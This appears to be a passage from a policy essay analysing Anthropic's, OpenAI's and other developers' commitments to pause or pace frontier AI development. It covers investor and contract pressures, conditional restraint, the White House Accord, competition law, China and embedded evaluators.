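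Mowshowitz puts more hope in stands that a company takes immediately, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, than in promises about what it will do later. Later events partly support this view. In February Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. But Anthropic paused some of its training that summer and postponed its next pretraining run in November, although no policy required either. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost, though six weeks may not be long enough to count.

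### Why a pause gets more expensive

A promise to pause is easy to make because the company gains recruits and goodwill at once but loses money only if the danger arrives. By then, it already has those benefits and looks only at the cost of pausing, which rises as the company grows. If a pause in the summer of 2026 had lost Anthropic a tenth of three months' sales, it would have given up about $1.6 billion. A year earlier, the same pause would have cost less than $330 million. The criticism it would face for breaking its word probably didn't grow as much in that time.

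Investors can add to the pressure without making any demands. A frontier developer has to raise money repeatedly, so it has a reason not to disappoint potential investors. Amodei described this problem to staff in 2025, when Anthropic was considering investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the hope of future money could give investors "soft power" and make it harder to resist their wishes. His solution was to accept only money that did not require Anthropic to grant such wishes and to refuse if the investors asked for more later, which is itself a promise to resist future pressure.

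Employees' shares add to the pressure to break such promises. Habryka estimates that the senior people who drafted and defended the old policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each, and that much money can sway even sincere people. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's employees could also become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review its risk reports, which makes it hard to find a reviewer with no stake in the company's success.

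Contracts for computing power also make it harder to hold back. Anthropic's deals are worth about $500 billion, or nearly eight years of revenue at its mid-2026 rate. Spread over ten years, the payments would average $50 billion a year, more than three-quarters of that annual revenue. A company with such obligations needs to keep growing, and a long pause would make them much harder to meet. During a pause, Anthropic could still use the chips to serve existing models or for safety research. In 2023 the company promised to plan its finances around a possible pause, but the governance commitments in version 3.4 no longer include such a plan.

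Anthropic's move to the stock market in autumn 2026 has mixed effects on its ability to hold back. It gives the company access to many more investors, so it depends less on any one of them. But the share price also shows publicly how much investors think each delay costs the company, and employees can see their shares lose value on the day it announces one. Shareholders can also sue a listed company that misleads them, which gives its lawyers a reason to make sure it keeps its promises, but also a reason to describe them as aims.

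### Whether the trust and the founders can resist

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect directors to its board, partly to protect its mission from such pressures. But under the policy, the chief executive and the employee who oversees the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the trustees could not veto the end of the commitment to pause. They may well have agreed with that change.

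In April 2026 the Trust gained powers over outside reviews, which could help the board learn about a danger that managers would rather play down, but the trustees still cannot order a pause. Critics also doubt that the directors elected by the trustees could dismiss the chief executive, because the company's agreement with its investors is not public. Mowshowitz sees little reason to have much confidence in the Trust, though it is better than nothing.

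Because the founders control the company, shareholders who want faster growth cannot outvote them, and Amodei can postpone a training run without fearing for his job. But he would still have to pay for chips and keep employees who could earn more elsewhere. Control also does not stop the founders from changing their own minds. They supported the promise to pause in 2023 and its removal in 2026, and shareholders did not have to force the change.

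Employees are another possible check. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. None of this would have stopped Anthropic from removing its commitment to pause, because it followed its procedures when it did so.

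### Good intentions can change too

A developer that keeps its position in order to do good with it later faces the same pressures. Its leaders may sincerely intend to use their lead to improve safety, support strict laws or drop out of the race if the danger becomes too great. But they will make those decisions under the conditions that led Anthropic to abandon its promise to pause. If a company has a 20% chance each year of becoming unwilling to make such a sacrifice, it has only about a 51% chance of still being willing after three years. Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's attitude towards pushing the frontier gradually changed suggests that a company can lose this willingness without anyone deciding to betray its mission.

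Restraint is more dependable when a developer exercises it immediately, because nobody can undo a delay that has already happened. Influence is also more dependable when a developer uses it immediately. SB 53, for example, will continue to bind Anthropic and its rivals even if Amodei changes his mind or leaves. A developer that keeps its market share for the sake of safety therefore has good reason to use its influence while its leaders still want to.

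## Holding back on condition that others do too

A developer can also use its influence to persuade its rivals to slow down at the same time. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all waited twelve weeks in November 2026, they would have gained the full twelve weeks, rather than the eight days Anthropic could have gained alone, without losing ground to one another. Only their lead over Chinese developers would have shrunk, from 17 weeks to about five.

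A promise to hold back if others do needs a trigger, a list of the companies that have to join, a way for each to check on the others, and a response to cheating. If the trigger is vague, a company can argue that it has not been met. If the list leaves out a capable rival, that rival can take the lead. And if nobody can detect and respond to cheating, each company does best by promising to wait and secretly carrying on.

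### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This goes further than a promise to pause, because OpenAI would give up its position and use its resources to help a competitor. In the Chicago economists' model, a merger of that kind would make AGI arrive later and more safely.

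But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and it would have strong reasons to decide that none was. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but to keep the promise, OpenAI would have to admit that people who left it partly over safety were now both ahead and more responsible.

OpenAI no longer seems to consider itself bound by the clause. In April 2026 it published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. They describe the company as "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years earlier. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said that five principles guided its work, and cited the new document rather than the charter.

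In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause and put its conditional promises in an appendix. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
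| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
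| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay covers the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, in which several companies are almost level and at least one is careless. A lead of eight days is hardly significant, and a single careless company near the frontier releases Anthropic from its promise to match careful rivals. That promise also depends on the others acting first. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same wording, all three might become careful, or each might wait for evidence that the others were careful.

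Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. As a check, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals already pose similar risks. The trustees therefore have more say over these decisions than over ordinary ones.

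Anthropic's call in June 2026 for a joint slowdown or pause was broader but vaguer. According to Scientific American, the company said the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. It suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The best-known agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, allowed each side to inspect the other's sites. It ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew.

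Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, doubted that Anthropic was sincere and told the magazine that Amodei probably wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The proposal doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere, because a developer that offers to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others accept.

| | Trigger | Who must join | How to check | Response to cheating |
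|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to AGI | Only OpenAI | OpenAI decides | None |
| Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals (February 2026) | Highly capable models | Every competitor that has or will soon have one | Anthropic's judgement | The promise lapses |
| Anthropic's call for a joint pause (June 2026) | Not specified | The leading laboratories | A credible method, still to be found | Not specified |

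### From an employees' letter to proposals for a law

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted the US government to help fill these gaps. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that more than 1,300 had signed and that they aimed to give the government the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Another commenter in the discussion did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

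The letter did not bind any company. The Institute for Progress has since recommended that the United States use its existing talks with China on AI to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. The two governments could do this without first deciding to slow down, and the preparation would let them arrange a slowdown more quickly if they later wanted one.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

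- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer gives outside assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- **Democratic coordination:** developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

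Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments.

Amodei's November outline for legislation would replace voluntary promises with duties for every company at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, let evaluators work inside the company, and submit their models to testing by the government or licensed outside testers. The government could block both releases and internal training, and could stop models above certain capability thresholds unless their developers had improved safety and security to match.

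The most original proposal is to slow recursive self-improvement by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

This is much stricter than the bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would have required the government to go to court to stop a model. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

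#### How much time the proposals would gain

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long these waits would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians and very uncertain. For the legal wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
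|---|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the postponement.

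Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work, but even the legal wait would provide less than half a year, so the capability thresholds would have to provide the rest. Lifland expects more from a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would also be easier to check than a threshold, because counting chips is easier than judging whether a model is safe enough.

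#### What binds Anthropic alone

Anthropic has already adopted the 14-day wait, though it wants the law to require one four to six times as long. It has also postponed pretraining, paused general releases of new frontier models, and begun to move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if its rivals did not do the same.

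Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement of 30 November, to $98.85. The week before, they had traded below $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Many things can move a share price in one day, but this rise does not support the fear that shareholders will punish any delay.

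### What the other developers did

Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the call for pacing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Parekh writes that Washington then called it a hoax.

OpenAI has taken the most visible steps since then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported on 23 September that Altman had called for global standards and rejected any level of catastrophic risk. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

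On the day Amodei published his outline for legislation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety standards and limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. OpenAI paused training that autumn in response to a security failure, and its promise to slow down has not yet made it lose its position.

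Google DeepMind and Musk have done less to act on their endorsements. Their clearest joint step came on 29 September, when Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The heads of Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia also signed, as did OpenAI's Brockman.

#### What the White House Accord requires

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors should make sure the company fixes any problems.

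The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
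| 31 December 2026 | Announced a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and includes no request to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Those terms may explain why Huang could sign the Accord after rejecting Amodei's call.

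The Accord could still make a later slowdown easier. It commits the six companies to meeting regularly to set safety standards, and auditors who already know a company's systems could also check whether it was keeping to a limit on the pace of development. But the Accord includes no Chinese developer, so its membership would be too narrow for a long pause.

### Competition law

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed among themselves to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from. American competition law exists to prevent such agreements, and a good motive may not excuse one. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government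 support.

Competition law gives developers a reason to slow down alone or support legislation rather than make specific conditional promises. A developer can lawfully slow down by itself, and a law that imposes the same wait on every company does not require them to agree with each other. A direct offer to wait 60 days if OpenAI does the same is harder to defend, because a court might see it as an invitation to collude. Shared safety tests are probably less legally risky than shared launch dates.

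### Rivals that would rather race

Legal permission would not help if a rival did not want to slow down. Karnofsky doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies just behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual restraint to an all-out race. A company in second place may not, since a joint pause would keep it there. The table below changes only B's preferences to reflect this. As before, 4 is best and 1 is worst.

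| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 3, B: 2 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A presses on** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 3 |

B gets 3 if both race but only 2 if both hold back, so it would refuse an agreement to hold back even if it trusted the agreement completely. A cannot persuade B by threatening to race, because B prefers a race to the agreement. Evaluators can remove B's doubts about what A is doing, but B would still have no reason to join.

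A government could force B to comply, or the leader could let B catch up before both slowed down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's restraint equilibrium. That might make the agreement attractive to B, but the leader would have to give up its lead, so a developer can lose some of its position even when its restraint is conditional.

Karnofsky's objection matters more the longer the pause. If a company three months behind kept racing while its rivals paused, it could take the lead in a year but not in six weeks. Karnofsky was also writing in February 2026, before Altman, Hassabis and Musk had backed pacing, and said that the situation could change. Their statements are weak evidence that it has, because a company hoping to exploit its rivals' pause would also praise the idea.

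#### China

Chinese developers are the most obvious companies that might keep going if others slowed down. Amodei thinks the American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, and the lead appears to be about four months based on Epoch AI's figures. Lifland estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of most office work by about four months. The United States could therefore probably adopt Amodei's speed limit without falling behind, even if China didn't, but it couldn't slow down much more than that.

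The many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary would require an international agreement. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips, and has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents. A hotline can help contain an accident, but neither country can use it to check whether the other is secretly training a larger model. Export controls give America more time to wait before China catches up, though they may also make Beijing suspect that a proposed slowdown is another way to hold China back.

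An agreement that China kept would also make some security precautions cheaper. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of the most dangerous models protect them against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible safety regime. If the Chinese government joined such a regime, American companies following this recommendation would no longer have to protect their model weights against that government.

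### Starting with small steps

Developers can begin before they have solved all these problems. One company can take a small step, see whether a rival does the same, and then take a larger one. Each step risks little, so the companies don't have to trust each other very much. The online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some reason for hope, because participants were more likely to play safe when their rival had just done so.

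Embedded evaluators are the best example so far. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI announced its own programme nine weeks later. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, to the White House Accord, which both companies signed in between, or to its own security failures.

A small step can start cooperation only if rivals can see it. They cannot see whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, but an evaluator with an employee's access could find out by reading internal records and questioning staff. Amodei wants evaluators to examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and check that companies keep their commitments. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

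OpenAI's rules for its evaluators cover secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, dispute resolution and what the evaluators may publish. They also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could address Karpf's fear that evaluators will go easy on a company they hope to join. But the evaluators will still depend on OpenAI's goodwill unless a law like the one Amodei proposes makes their access compulsory.

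METR is one of OpenAI's evaluators, and Amodei has named it as the kind of organisation he wants inside every frontier developer. An organisation that worked in both companies could tell each whether the other was keeping to a waiting period, without revealing any technical secrets. It would have to report quickly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models restraint can break down when companies learn too late what their rivals are doing. A rule that let a company delay an evaluator's findings for months would therefore remove much of the benefit.

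Anthropic could also make it easier for competitors to reciprocate its steps. It has said how long it will wait, but not what it would do if OpenAI or Google waited too. If it told Congress that it would accept a 30-day wait as soon as the law required the same of its competitors, those companies would know what they could gain by supporting the law, and Anthropic would not need a private agreement with any of them.
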